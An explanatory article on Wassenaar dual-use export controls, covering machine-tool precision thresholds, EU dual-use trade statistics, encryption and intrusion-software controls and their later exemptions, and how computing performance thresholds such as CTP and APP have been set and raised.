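If ordinary products improve while a threshold stays the same, the entry covers a growing share of the market. Several thresholds in Category 2 have stayed the same for 25 years. The British list of December 2025 has the same figures as the Wassenaar list of December 2000 for hot isostatic presses, for machines that finish gears more than 1,250 millimetres in diameter, and for drills that can bore deeper than five metres. The formula for coordinate measuring machines also has the same numbers, although the negotiators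 changed the measure of error it applies to.

A threshold may be unchanged because it still makes sense. Five metres, for example, may be a reasonable limit for a drill if the military interest is in long barrels and shafts. But an obsolete threshold can also survive, either because one government blocks the consensus needed to change it or because nobody proposes a new one.

The states do remove items from the list. In 2010 it still covered technology for producing aromatic polyamide fibres such as Kevlar, which go into tyres and gloves as well as body armour. That entry now reads "Not used" in the current British list. So does a control from 2000 on technology for interactive graphics in machine-tool controllers, once an advanced feature. The Wassenaar Arrangement said its 2025 revisions took account of market trends as well as technology and security.

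### Where the line falls in different industries

This table gives one simplified entry for each kind of product, and most entries have further conditions and exemptions. The parameters for electronics, telecoms, lasers, cameras, navigation, marine equipment and gas turbines follow the December 2022 edition.

| Industry | Civilian product | Military use | Main parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Five-axis milling machine | Making engine and missile parts | How closely an axis returns to the same position |
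| Composites | Carbon-fibre laminate | Airframes, rocket nozzles | Fibre stiffness and strength relative to weight |
| Electronics | Signal converter in a phone mast | Radar receivers | Bits of resolution and samples per second |
| Telecoms | Electronically steered antenna | Links that are hard to jam | Frequency and, in some bands, radiated power |
| Lasers | Laser for cutting car bodies | Damaging sensors or drones | Output power, wavelength and beam quality |
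| Cameras | Thermal camera for finding heat leaks | Night sights | Frame rate: uncooled cameras at 9 frames a second or fewer are exempt |
| Navigation | Gyroscope for surveying | Missile guidance | Drift, in degrees per hour |
| Marine | Tethered robot for inspecting pipelines | Work on seabed cables and sensors | Design depth of more than 1,000 metres |
| Gas turbines | Engine for a fast ferry | Warship propulsion | Continuous power and fuel consumption |

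In each row, the civilian and military products can be physically the same. Governments use a performance threshold because they assume that armed forces gain most from the best versions, while most civilian customers can manage with less. This works for thermal cameras, because finding a stationary heat leak requires less performance than tracking a running soldier. It works less well for machine tools, because makers of civilian aircraft engines want the same precision as makers of military ones.

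### Machine tools

A machine tool cuts or grinds a solid piece of material into shape. In turning, the workpiece spins against a fixed cutter. In milling, the cutter spins and moves over the workpiece. In grinding, a rough wheel removes a thin layer to leave a precise surface.

**Numerical control** means that a computer directs these movements from a program of coordinates. Entry 2.B.1 covers machines that can be equipped with it according to the manufacturer's specification, so an exporter cannot avoid the entry by shipping the machine and its controller separately. Entry 2.D.2 covers software that lets a controller coordinate more than four axes at once.

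**An axis** is a line that the machine can move along or rotate around. A basic milling machine has three linear axes: left and right, forward and back, and up and down. A five-axis machine adds two rotations, so the cutter can approach the workpiece from almost any angle. Under the list, an axis counts only if the controller can move it together with others to follow a curve ("contouring control" in the list). A tilting spindle counts as a rotary axis, but a second rotary table that only holds another workpiece does not, because it gives the cutter no new way to reach the first one.

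These capabilities matter for weapons because many military parts have curved surfaces and fine tolerances. Jet engine blades and submarine propeller blades both twist along their length, and an uneven surface on a propeller can make noise that sonar picks up. A workshop can sometimes make such parts on a three-axis machine by repeatedly unclamping and turning the workpiece, but each new position adds error and time. Civilian workshops use five-axis machines for the same reasons, to make turbocharger wheels, moulds and artificial knees.

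#### Accuracy and repeatability

In 2000 and 2010 the main threshold was positioning accuracy, or how far an axis may stop from where the controller sent it. By 2022 the states had replaced it with **unidirectional positioning repeatability**, or how much the stopping points vary when the axis repeatedly approaches the same target from the same direction.

Suppose a controller sends an axis to 100 millimetres ten times, and each time the axis stops within a fraction of a micrometre of 100.010 millimetres. The axis is inaccurate by about 10 micrometres but has excellent repeatability. Its owner can correct most of the error by programming the controller to aim 10 micrometres short. If the stopping points were scattered, no fixed correction would help. The states may have changed the measure because repeatability better reflects the quality of the machine itself.

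The international standard ISO 230-2 defines repeatability at a target position as four times the standard deviation of the stopping points, and the axis's repeatability is the largest value at any target. A repeatability of 0.9 micrometres therefore means a standard deviation of at most 0.9 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.23 micrometres at each target, about 1/300 of the thickness of a human hair (roughly 70 micrometres).

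The table compares the thresholds in the 2000 and 2010 lists with those in the December 2022 edition and the British list of December 2025. A machine is covered if its value on at least one linear axis is at or below the threshold shown.

| Machine | 2000 and 2010: accuracy | 2022 and 2025: repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Turning, two or more axes | 4.5 µm | 0.9 µm if the axis is shorter than 1 m; otherwise 1.1 µm |
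| Milling, three linear axes and one rotary | 4.5 µm | 0.9 µm if the axis is shorter than 1 m; otherwise 1.1 µm |
| Milling, five or more axes | All machines covered | 0.9 µm below 1 m; 1.4 µm from 1 m to below 4 m; 6.0 µm from 4 m |
| Grinding, three or four axes | 3.0 µm | 1.1 µm |
| Grinding, five or more axes | All machines covered | 1.1 µm below 1 m; 1.4 µm from 1 m to below 4 m; 6.0 µm from 4 m |

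The turning thresholds of 4.5 and 0.9 measure different things, so the fall does not mean that the threshold became five times more demanding. The change is clearer for five-axis machines. In 2000 and 2010, any five-axis milling machine needed a licence, however imprecise, unless an exemption applied. In the newer lists, this entry no longer covers less precise five-axis machines.

For example, two five-axis milling machines might both have a repeatability of 1.2 micrometres on every axis. The smaller machine's linear axes are all 0.8 metres long, so the threshold is 0.9 micrometres and the entry does not cover it. The larger machine has a 1.2-metre axis, for which the threshold is 1.4 micrometres, so the entry does cover it. The thresholds are looser for long axes, presumably because a long axis that repeats well is harder to build. Both machines would have been covered in 2010. The exporter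 of the smaller one still has to check 2B201, a separate machine-tool entry for nuclear purposes.

Instead of testing every machine it sells, a manufacturer can select five machines of one model, measure each axis and use the average as the model's stated value. If that value misses the control threshold by no more than 0.7 micrometres, the manufacturer should confirm it every 18 months. The smaller machine in the example misses by 0.3 micrometres, so its maker would have to keep testing. This rule stops a company from relying for years on an old test after improving the model.

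The entry also exempts machines limited to making certain products, including crankshafts, cutting tools, jewellery and, more recently, false teeth. A general-purpose machine is not exempt, even if a jeweller buys it.

Governments that worry about a particular destination can restrict much more ordinary equipment. The British schedule *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology* extends to machine tools with a positioning accuracy of 30 micrometres on any linear axis. That is more than six times the old Wassenaar figure of 4.5 micrometres, although the two use different editions of the ISO standard.

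### How much trade is affected?

The share of trade "under export control" can mean four things: trade under customs codes that include some listed items, trade in goods that meet the control parameters, exports that governments licensed, or exports that they refused. The latest EU figures for each are below, with the total on which each percentage is based.

| Quantity | Year | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
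| Trade under customs codes that include some listed items | 2014 | About €1,100 billion | 24% of all exports, including trade between member states |
| Estimated trade in dual-use items | 2020 | €128 billion | 2.7% of all exports, including trade between member states |
| Authorised exports | 2024 | €77.6 billion | 3% of goods exports to countries outside the EU |
| Refused exports | 2024 | €0.2 billion | 0.01% of goods exports to countries outside the EU |

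#### Customs codes and controlled goods

Customs officers classify goods mainly for tariffs, so their codes seldom match the control entries. One code may cover a pump that needs a licence and a hundred that do not. For their 2015 study of the EU's dual-use rules, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the consultancy Ecorys used a table linking the EU control list to 1,204 customs codes. Exports under those codes made up 24 per cent of all exports from EU countries.

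The study treats this figure as an upper limit. The codes include about €23 billion of gold and €27 billion of refined petroleum products sold outside the EU, along with telephones, cruise ships and ferries, and hardly any of those goods would have needed a licence.

To estimate how much of this trade really involved controlled goods, the Commission's Joint Research Centre compared customs data with licensing data for 2013. In *Dual-use trade figures and how they combine* (2015), it put dual-use exports at no more than 3.3 per cent of all EU exports, or about €150 billion. SIPRI explains the steps. Exports under the customs codes to destinations where companies would normally apply for an individual or global licence made up 5.8 per cent of all EU exports. The licensing data for those destinations came to only 0.94 per cent, so the customs figure was too high by a factor of about six:

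5.8 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 6.2

The centre then applied the same correction to all exports under the codes, including those to other member states and to close partners such as the United States. Those exports came to about 20 per cent of the total, which gave the estimate of 3.3 per cent. SIPRI applied the same correction to its own figure of 24 per cent and got 3.9 per cent.

The calculation assumes that controlled goods make up the same proportion of each kind of trade. Nobody had measured whether they do, because most sales between member states need no licence and so leave no licensing record. Danish figures suggest that the proportion varies a great deal. In 2014 Denmark's licensed exports, excluding those under EU general licences, were worth €82.5 million, or 1.2 per cent of its exports outside the EU under the relevant codes. The EU-wide share in 2013 was about 11 per cent. The estimate is therefore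 more useful as an order of magnitude for the EU than as a guide to any one country.

The European Commission later estimated that dual-use trade made up 2.7 per cent of all exports in 2020. The estimate excludes services and technology sent electronically, although the controls cover these too. The Commission also says that dual-use items typically come from the high-tech end of their industries, as one would expect of a list based on performance thresholds.

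#### Licensed exports

The €77.6 billion for 2024 is the value of exports that member states authorised or that companies reported under general licences. As a share of exports, it looks larger than the 2.7 per cent estimate for 2020 because it is measured against a smaller total, exports to countries outside the EU.

Almost half of it, €36.5 billion, came from global licences. These often have estimated or open-ended values, so the figure covers what companies were allowed to ship, not necessarily what they shipped. Individual export licences accounted for another €24 billion, and EU general licences for €9 billion. About 85 per cent of the 133,470 authorisations and notifications fell under EU or national general licences.

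The total also covers much more than the Wassenaar list. Nuclear materials, facilities and equipment made up 36 per cent of the value of individual authorisations, and the Wassenaar list has no nuclear category. Telecommunications and information security came second, with 20 per cent. Materials processing had the most authorisations, with 5,891. That category includes machine tools, but also pumps, valves and fermenters that other regimes control because they can be used to make chemical or biological weapons.

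China was the largest destination for individual authorisations, with €9.6 billion, or 36 per cent of their value, followed by the United States with 10 per cent. The list therefore did not generally keep European companies out of the Chinese market, although these totals do not show which products officials approved.

Authorised exports were worth €31 billion in 2020, €57.3 billion in 2022 and €71 billion in 2023. These totals are not directly comparable, because the 2020 figure covers only individual and global licences, and in January 2024 the Commission introduced new guidelines for collecting the data. Without general licences, the 2024 total would still be about €68 billion, but open-ended licence values, higher prices and fuller reporting could explain part of the rise, so the totals don't establish that controlled trade more than doubled in four years. They also exclude Britain, which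 has supplied no data to the EU since 2019.

#### Refused exports

EU member states refused 487 exports in 2024, about one for every 38 individual licences. These refusals were worth about 0.25 per cent of the value the states authorised. In 2022 they refused 831 exports worth €0.98 billion (European Commission, 2025), or roughly 0.03 per cent of goods exports outside the EU.

Refusals are a poor measure of how much trade the controls prevent. A company that expects a refusal may not apply, and a foreign buyer who expects a delay may choose another supplier. Companies also withdraw applications, which then count as neither authorised nor refused. But some of the refused deals might have fallen through anyway. The real effect on trade could be well above 0.01 per cent, but the number of refusals is not enough to estimate it.

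The figures show that the list reaches into many industries but covers a small part of what most of them sell. A pump maker may have hundreds of products under a relevant customs code and need a licence for only two. It still has to check them all to find those two, so the value of licensed trade understates how many companies have to deal with the list.

### Is "dual-use" a property of the product?

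The thresholds and statistics all assume that governments can say which products are dual-use. Evans (2009) challenged that assumption in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that drew on interviews with officials, lawyers and people in industry. He argued that how governments define a technology depends as much on the social relations around it as on its physical features.

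Evans identified three ways of framing dual-use technology. In the hierarchical framing, which he found dominant in the Arrangement, it is a problem of control, and governments must decide what to keep from whom. In the competitive framing, it is a problem of marketability. In the egalitarian framing, which he saw as only beginning to appear, it is a problem of open access.

People can agree on every number in a thermal camera's data sheet and still disagree about whether the camera belongs on the list. A defence official may see a night sight that an enemy could buy. The manufacturer may see a product for fire brigades that a foreign competitor will sell if the manufacturer cannot. A university researcher may see an instrument whose design other scientists should be able to study.

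Evans therefore sees the list as a classification system that records the outcome of political and economic arguments and shapes later ones. Once a control exists, for example, the states tend to negotiate next over where to set its threshold. He found that they had dealt adequately with some awkward cases, such as quantum cryptography, which uses the physics of single particles to protect a message. They had much more trouble with computers and focal plane arrays, the grids of detectors inside thermal cameras and other imaging devices.

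The usual reply is that officials can apply a number without agreeing on what dual-use means. Evans himself traces how CoCom moved from naming technologies to listing parameters, and how Wassenaar's drafting guidelines ruled out subjective controls. Two laboratories that follow ISO 230-2 should get nearly the same repeatability for the same milling machine, whatever their governments think of the buyer. The exporter can also find out before signing a contract whether the machine needs a licence.

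This explains well how to apply an entry once it exists, but not why governments set its limits where they did. Measurement could not have settled the negotiators' decision to cover every five-axis milling machine in 2010 and only the more precise ones later, or British officials' choice of 30 micrometres for their schedule. Those decisions depended on how much risk and lost trade governments would accept. Parameters also leave gaps where an entry relies on phrases such as "specially designed". Evans is therefore more persuasive about how governments write the list than about how companies use most of it from day to day.

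Evans's argument is strongest for technology that people can send without shipping anything. Export control assumes that a government can keep a technology from some people while others have it, and Evans argued that controls on intangible transfers call this assumption into question. A customs officer can stop a milling machine at a port, but once an engineer has emailed its drawings, the recipient can copy them and pass them on, however precisely the list defines them.

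## What happened when encryption and hacking software were controlled?

Software, like emailed drawings, is hard to control because anyone with a copy can make more. The Wassenaar states have nevertheless put two widely used kinds on the list: encryption, which keeps data secret, and tools for breaking into computers. In both cases the controls covered ordinary commercial or defensive work, and governments later wrote exemptions to let it continue.

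### Why encryption is on the list

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armed forces need it to protect their orders, and intelligence agencies want to read the orders of other countries' forces. Banks, hospitals and phone makers use the same mathematics, so a cipher built for civilian use can also protect military secrets.

Category 5, Part 2 of the list controls encryption products mainly by key length, and it covers those with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. In symmetric encryption the sender and the recipient share one key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The table shows how long an attacker who could test a trillion keys a second would need to try every possible key.

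| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 11 billion billion years |

Asymmetric encryption uses one key to lock a message and another to unlock it. Attackers have better methods against it than trying every key, so its thresholds are higher, at 512 bits for systems such as RSA, which rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and 112 bits for those based on elliptic curves. The December 2022 edition of the list also covers several methods meant to resist quantum computers, including Kyber, with no minimum key length.

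The entry applies only to cryptography that keeps data confidential. It doesn't cover a program that uses cryptography only to check passwords or sign documents, however long the program's keys are.

### The 64-bit limit and its removal

In December 1998 the participating states agreed to require no licence for products with symmetric keys of up to 56 bits, or up to 64 bits if the products were on general sale. This relaxed the controls on hardware but partly tightened those on software, because the General Software Note had until then exempted retail programs whatever their key length. The United States and a few other members had not applied that exemption to encryption. Browsers with 128-bit keys were already available to Americans, so the limit was low even then.

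According to the list the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted in December 1999, the 64-bit limit on software was valid until 3 December 2000, and renewing it would require unanimous consent. Consensus usually allows a single government to block a change, but here a single government that disliked the limit could end it by refusing to renew it.

The plenary met two days before the deadline and removed the limit for both hardware and software. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of December 2000, the paragraph that contained it reads "Deleted". The 56-bit threshold was still in the list in 2022. Almost every phone and laptop now exceeds it, so it is mostly the exemptions that separate ordinary products from special ones.

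### How an ordinary app qualifies today

The main exemption is the Cryptography Note. Suppose that a Swedish company sells a messaging app with 256-bit encryption through an app store. Under the text the Wassenaar Arrangement published in December 2022, the company would work through these steps:

1. **Does the app encrypt data to keep it confidential, with a key above the threshold?** It does, so the company has to go on.
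2. **Is it a kind of product the entry covers?** The entry covers security products, communication and networking products, and products that mainly store or process information. A messaging app is a communication product. For anything else, such as a game, the entry applies only if the encryption component would itself be controlled as a separate product.
3. **Can the public buy it from stock without restriction?** Online sales count. The app must also be of potential interest to a wide range of people and businesses, who must be able to find out its price and main functions without consulting the seller. Asking for a price does not count as consulting.
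4. **Is the encryption hard for users to change?** An app that let them plug in a cipher of their own would probably fail.
5. **Can users install it without substantial further support from the supplier?**
6. **Can the company give the authorities the technical details if they ask?**

If every answer is yes, the encryption entry does not apply and the company needs no licence under it. The company could still need one if it built a version for a foreign defence ministry with the ministry's own cipher, because that version would not be on general sale. In doubtful cases, officials may consider the price, the quantity, the typical customers and how much skill the product requires.

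A company that runs a web application usually has less to check, because its foreign customers encrypt the connection with their own browsers and its server software stays in its data centre. If it sells that software for customers to install themselves, it needs to check whether export controls apply. The package can qualify for the mass-market exemption if it has a public price and an open download page, but not if customers must discuss their needs with a sales team before buying.

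The retail exemption in the General Software Note does not apply to encryption, so the Cryptography Note provides a separate one. It adds the conditions on changing the encryption and on giving details to officials, and it also covers hardware. Another paragraph of the note covers components. Wireless chips made for an exempt phone, for example, can qualify even though they aren't sold in shops, provided that security is not their main function, they don't change the phone's encryption, and their features are fixed rather than made to a customer's specification.

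The Wassenaar Arrangement's public-domain exemption applies to encryption, so a programmer can publish the source code of a strong cipher without a licence, even though foreign armies can copy it.

The Cryptography Note does not exempt equipment for defeating encryption. Entry 5.A.4 covers codebreaking systems and certain devices that bypass a phone's lock and copy the raw contents of its memory. Exporters should check the current text of the main entry, 5A002 in national lists, because the UK government's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025) included it among planned amendments.

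### The 2013 entries on hacking tools

During the Arab Spring, activists discovered that repressive governments were using Western surveillance products against dissidents. According to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, and campaigners pressed the British government to restrict exports of intrusion tools. Britain and France proposed new controls, and the plenary adopted them in December 2013. The negotiations were confidential, and the result surprised the cyber industry, according to Covington's *Wassenaar cyber-surveillance controls and US exceptionalism* (2018).

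The states defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to escape detection by monitoring tools, or to overcome the defences of a computer or networked device. It must also do at least one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or change data on it;
- alter the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

The entries cover equipment, software and technology related to intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. If they did control it, a traveller whose phone was infected with spyware could be exporting a controlled item. The original wording, still in the list the Wassenaar Arrangement (2015) issued that March, applied to equipment (entry 4.A.5) and software (4.D.4) specially made or adapted to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. A third entry, 4.E.1.c, covers technology for developing intrusion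 software.

One intended target was the kind of toolkit the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police forces and intelligence agencies. An officer could use it to prepare spyware, plant it on a suspect's phone and read what it sent back. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb trade in such systems and did not mean to control the malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) that researchers study.

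### Why security researchers objected

Researchers who look for flaws have to defeat a computer's defences too. Suppose a researcher in Toronto finds a flaw in a browser made in California. To convince the maker, she sends a short program that gets past the browser's protections and runs a command, with an explanation of how she built it. The program fits the definition of intrusion software. The explanation could count as technology for developing it, so she might need a licence to send her report.

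A researcher who found a flaw could avoid the control by publishing everything about it, because information in the public domain is exempt. But then criminals would learn of the flaw at the same time as the people who have to fix it. The control threatened researchers' usual, more careful practice of telling the maker privately and waiting for a repair.

Companies had a similar complaint about testing tools. Penetration testers attack a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Like spyware toolkits, their software may generate exploits, deliver them and control the compromised machines. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, argued that the definition also covered protective products that hook into a system and modify its code. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) warned that the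 old wording could seriously hinder people fighting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) from sharing the tools that criminals use to command them.

Privacy International, which supported the control, conceded in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that the entries could unintentionally catch legitimate security products. Access Now was less worried. It reviewed sales brochures, public accounts and technical documents, and concluded that the controls applied to a narrow group of systems marketed for intelligence work.

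That reading is plausible for equipment and software, which had to be specially designed or modified for the listed purpose, but less so for technology. Entry 4.E.1.c applied to know-how for any intrusion software, whether or not anyone planned to use it in a surveillance product. Unlike the paragraph on technology for the toolkits, the entry did not refer to the General Technology Note, which limits control to information "required" for a listed item.

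### The American proposal of 2015

On 20 May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its plan for adopting the entries (Federal Register, 2015). The plan went further than the Wassenaar text. As Hinck explains, companies would have needed licences for penetration-testing products already on the market, and possibly for any exploit they sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. The bureau also withdrew exemptions for commercially available software that would have covered many of these products, and it offered no exception for research. It planned to refuse most applications for products that exploited flaws unknown to the software's maker.

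Security companies, independent researchers and digital rights groups sent many objections. Many feared that a vague definition would stifle the international exchanges needed to deal with new attacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015). The bureau published a long set of answers to common questions, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said made the scope less clear. The Commerce Department then withdrew the proposal.

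A milder US rule would have left the Wassenaar text unchanged. In late February 2016 the US government filed a proposal to renegotiate the controls, SC Media reported, and in March the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that it would try to have them removed. American negotiators brought technical experts from the industry, but in December 2016 they failed to persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower language.

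Most of those members had less reason to hurry. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the US delegation, wrote in The Hill that every member except the United States had already put the 2013 entries into national law. She had called the controls' aim "noble" in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*, but feared they would stop defenders from exchanging what they needed to analyse flaws and malware. The United States raised the matter again in 2017, with support from the software industry group BSA (2017).

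### What changed in 2017

The December 2017 plenary did not change the definition of intrusion software but added exemptions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists one new note to 4.D.4, two to 4.E.1, and definitions of "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response".

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means giving the people who deal with an attack the information they need. The researcher in Toronto can now send her explanation to the browser's maker without a licence, but the exemption doesn't apply if she sells it to a company that collects exploits for spyware.

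Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 now cover items for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software, which is narrower than the old wording about operating or communicating with it. Hinck lists this among the 2017 changes, but the Arrangement's summary for that year doesn't list a rewording of 4.A.5, so the states probably agreed to it earlier.

This table compares the main objections with the text of December 2022.

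| Objection | Change to the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers would need licences to report flaws | Exemption for technology shared in vulnerability disclosure | Mostly met |
| Defenders could not share information during an attack | Exemption for technology shared in incident response | Mostly met |
| "Operation" and "communication" could cover defensive tools | Narrower wording on command and control | Partly met |
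| Ordinary update software could match the entry | Exemption for updates the system's owner or administrator authorises, unless they install intrusion software or a tool for it | Mostly met |
| Penetration-testing tools resemble spyware toolkits | No general exemption | Not met |
| The definition of intrusion software is too broad | None | Not met |

The first two results are "mostly met" because the exemptions cover only technology. A researcher who wants to send the maker a tool that automatically generates exploits still has to check 4.D.4, even if the maker needs the tool to understand the flaw. A further note preserves national authorities' right to check that people who rely on the exemptions comply with them.

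The United States addressed some of the remaining problems when it adopted the entries in a rule published in the Federal Register in October 2021, almost eight years after the plenary had agreed on them. The rule created a licence exception for cybersecurity exports, called ACE. It restricts exports for malicious purposes and to certain countries and governments, but broadly permits legitimate work, including network testing, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The distinctions are intricate enough that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued another set of answers, *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). A penetration tester in another member state cannot rely on ACE and has to look for an equivalent in local law.

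### The narrower entry on network surveillance

The other British and French concern was equipment that monitors a whole country's internet traffic. Entry 5.A.1.j, also from 2013, covers a system only if it does all of the following on a network as large as a national backbone:

- analyses traffic at the level of applications such as email or video calls;
- extracts selected content and metadata, such as who contacted whom;
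- indexes what it extracts.

The system must also be specially designed to search the results by personal details, such as a name or email address, and to map a person's or group's contacts. Equipment specially designed for marketing or for managing the quality of a network is exempt. The entry therefore does not cover a phone company's device for diagnosing frozen video calls, even if it inspects the same traffic as a police system.

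Access Now considered this definition narrower than the one for intrusion software. Because a product must meet every condition, the entry is less likely to cover ordinary network equipment but easier to design around. A supplier might sell a system that collects and indexes messages but leave another company's software to map contacts. The list has since gained a related entry, 5.D.1.e, for software that helps police search data handed over by telecoms companies and map or track the people in it.

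The EU's dual-use regulation adopts and expands on the Wassenaar standards (SIPRI, 2026). Article 5 contains a catch-all control for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. This control can cover a product that misses one of the conditions in 5.A.1.j, but the exporter has to find out more about the buyer.

### Why these entries were hard to get right

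Carbon fibre for a missile usually has to perform better than carbon fibre for a bicycle, so a performance threshold can separate much of the military trade from the civilian trade. Software seldom has such a threshold. A bank and an army can both use 256-bit keys, and a penetration tester's exploit has to work as well as a spy's. The negotiators defined encryption and hacking software by what it does, so the definitions also covered commercial and defensive products that do the same thing.

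They then had to separate the uses by other means. The encryption exemption depends largely on how a company sells its product, and the exemption for vulnerability disclosure on who receives the information and why. Officials can check a price list more easily than they can tell whether an email about a browser flaw went to someone who meant to repair it.

The consensus rule affected how quickly the states could correct their mistakes. The 64-bit limit on retail encryption lasted two years. It had an expiry date, so its opponents could end it by blocking renewal. The exemptions for security research took four years, because the 2013 entries stayed in force while the members disagreed. The states still occasionally use expiry dates. In 2017 they agreed to one aerospace entry for only two years. A similar clause in the intrusion-software entries would have given the critics more leverage, but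 it would also have allowed any one government, including one that buys spyware, to end the control.

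## How is computing power measured for export control, from supercomputers to AI chips?

Officials can measure a computer's speed, so governments can set a threshold for computers, which they could not do for hacking tools. They have had more trouble deciding which speed to measure, because a chip that is very fast with short, rough numbers may be slow with long, precise ones. Export controls have used three main measures since the 1990s. The Wassenaar states used the first two for computers of all kinds, and the United States alone introduced the third for AI chips.

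### Composite theoretical performance

In the 1990s and early 2000s the list measured computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. The calculation takes up seven pages of the list the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted in December 1999. A manufacturer had to go through three steps:

1. Work out how many operations each arithmetic unit in the computer could complete in a microsecond.
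2. Multiply the result by an adjustment for word length, meaning the number of bits in each number the unit handled.
3. Add up the units, counting the fastest in full and the others at a discount.

The adjustment for word length was:

L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, since 1/3 + 64/96 = 1, and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. Suppose that a unit could do 500 million 32-bit additions a second. That is 500 per microsecond, so its theoretical performance was 500 × 2/3 ≈ 333 Mtops. If the computer had two such units sharing a memory, the second counted at 75 per cent:

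333 + (0.75 × 333) ≈ 583 Mtops

For units that did not share a memory, the discount grew as more were added. The second to the 32nd each counted at 75 per cent, and any beyond the 256th at 30 per cent. These percentages were lower if the channels between the units carried less than 20 megabytes a second.

The 1999 list also had a separate entry for graphics accelerators, based on how fast they could draw three-dimensional shapes. The participating states dropped the entry in 2001. These chips were then used mostly for graphics in games and engineering software, but later generations are now used to train AI models.

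### Adjusted peak performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why American officials had decided by 2004 that CTP no longer worked. Cheap desktop processors had gained extra instructions for sound and video, which work on short numbers. CTP counted these instructions, so it overstated the scientific performance of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two. It also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, the machines officials most wanted to control. These are special-order machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once.

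People had been suggesting replacements since 1999. Some wanted simply to count a computer's processors, while others wanted to include the speed of its memory or of the links between processors. Officials concluded that all of these would be hard to define or require more confidential data from manufacturers. They chose to count only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations. The United States proposed the new measure in April 2005, and the plenary adopted it that December.

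A floating-point number has a set of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and a 64-bit one holds about 16 decimal digits. Adjusted peak performance (APP) is the peak rate at which a computer adds and multiplies numbers of this length or longer, after an adjustment for the type of processor. The list the Wassenaar Arrangement (2010) issued gives the formula:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

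R is a processor's peak rate, which the manufacturer finds by multiplying its 64-bit operations per clock cycle by its cycles per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second.

The weights reflect the share of peak speed that different machines deliver in practice. American officials chose 0.9 for vector machines after looking at standard benchmark results and a range of applications. They called the 0.3 for other machines a "rough approximation" of how those machines compared. To qualify as a vector processor, a chip needs at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers, each holding at least 64 numbers.

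A hypothetical server processor has 64 cores, each of which completes 16 operations per cycle at 3 billion cycles a second. Its peak rate is 64 × 16 × 3 billion ≈ 3.07 trillion operations a second. It is not a vector processor, so its APP is 0.3 × 3.07 ≈ 0.92 WT. A server with 32 of these processors sharing one memory would have an APP of about 29.5 WT.

When manufacturers calculate a computer's APP, they do not add up processors that are connected only by an ordinary network or by software. A thousand small servers in a room therefore count as a thousand computers with a low APP each, even if their owner runs one simulation across all of them. The rule partly reflected governments' inability to control such clusters. The first APP threshold was set with the knowledge that Chinese institutions had already built clusters from ordinary parts that ranked among the 500 fastest computers in the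 world.

### Why the threshold kept rising

This table shows how the main threshold for computers has changed. The figures for 1998 and before are American; the rest are from Wassenaar.

| Date | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1998 | CTP | 260 Mtops |
| 1998 | CTP | 2,000 Mtops |
| December 1999 edition | CTP | 6,500 Mtops |
| June 2005 edition | CTP | 190,000 Mtops |
| December 2005 plenary | APP | 0.75 WT |
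| December 2009 plenary | APP | 1.5 WT |
| December 2013 plenary | APP | 8 WT |
| December 2015 plenary | APP | 12.5 WT |
| December 2016 plenary | APP | 16 WT |
| By 2021 | APP | 29 WT |
| December 2021 plenary | APP | 70 WT |

The CTP threshold rose 29-fold between the December 1999 list and the one the Wassenaar Arrangement (2005) issued in June 2005. The states then raised the APP threshold in 2009, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced, and again in 2011, according to its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). A 2013 increase brought the threshold to 8 WT in the Wassenaar Arrangement's next edition, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) put that increase into American law. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the threshold again, and a year later it rose from 12.5 to 16 WT, as WorldECR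 (2017) reported. From 2005 to 2021 the APP threshold rose about 93-fold, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains the most recent of these increases. Manufacturers in participating states were selling servers with 32 processor sockets that came close to the 29 WT limit, and the next generation of processors would have pushed them past it. Banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories were buying such servers to run databases and detect fraud. The states raised the limit to 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth. The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the limit was only keeping pace with the technology.

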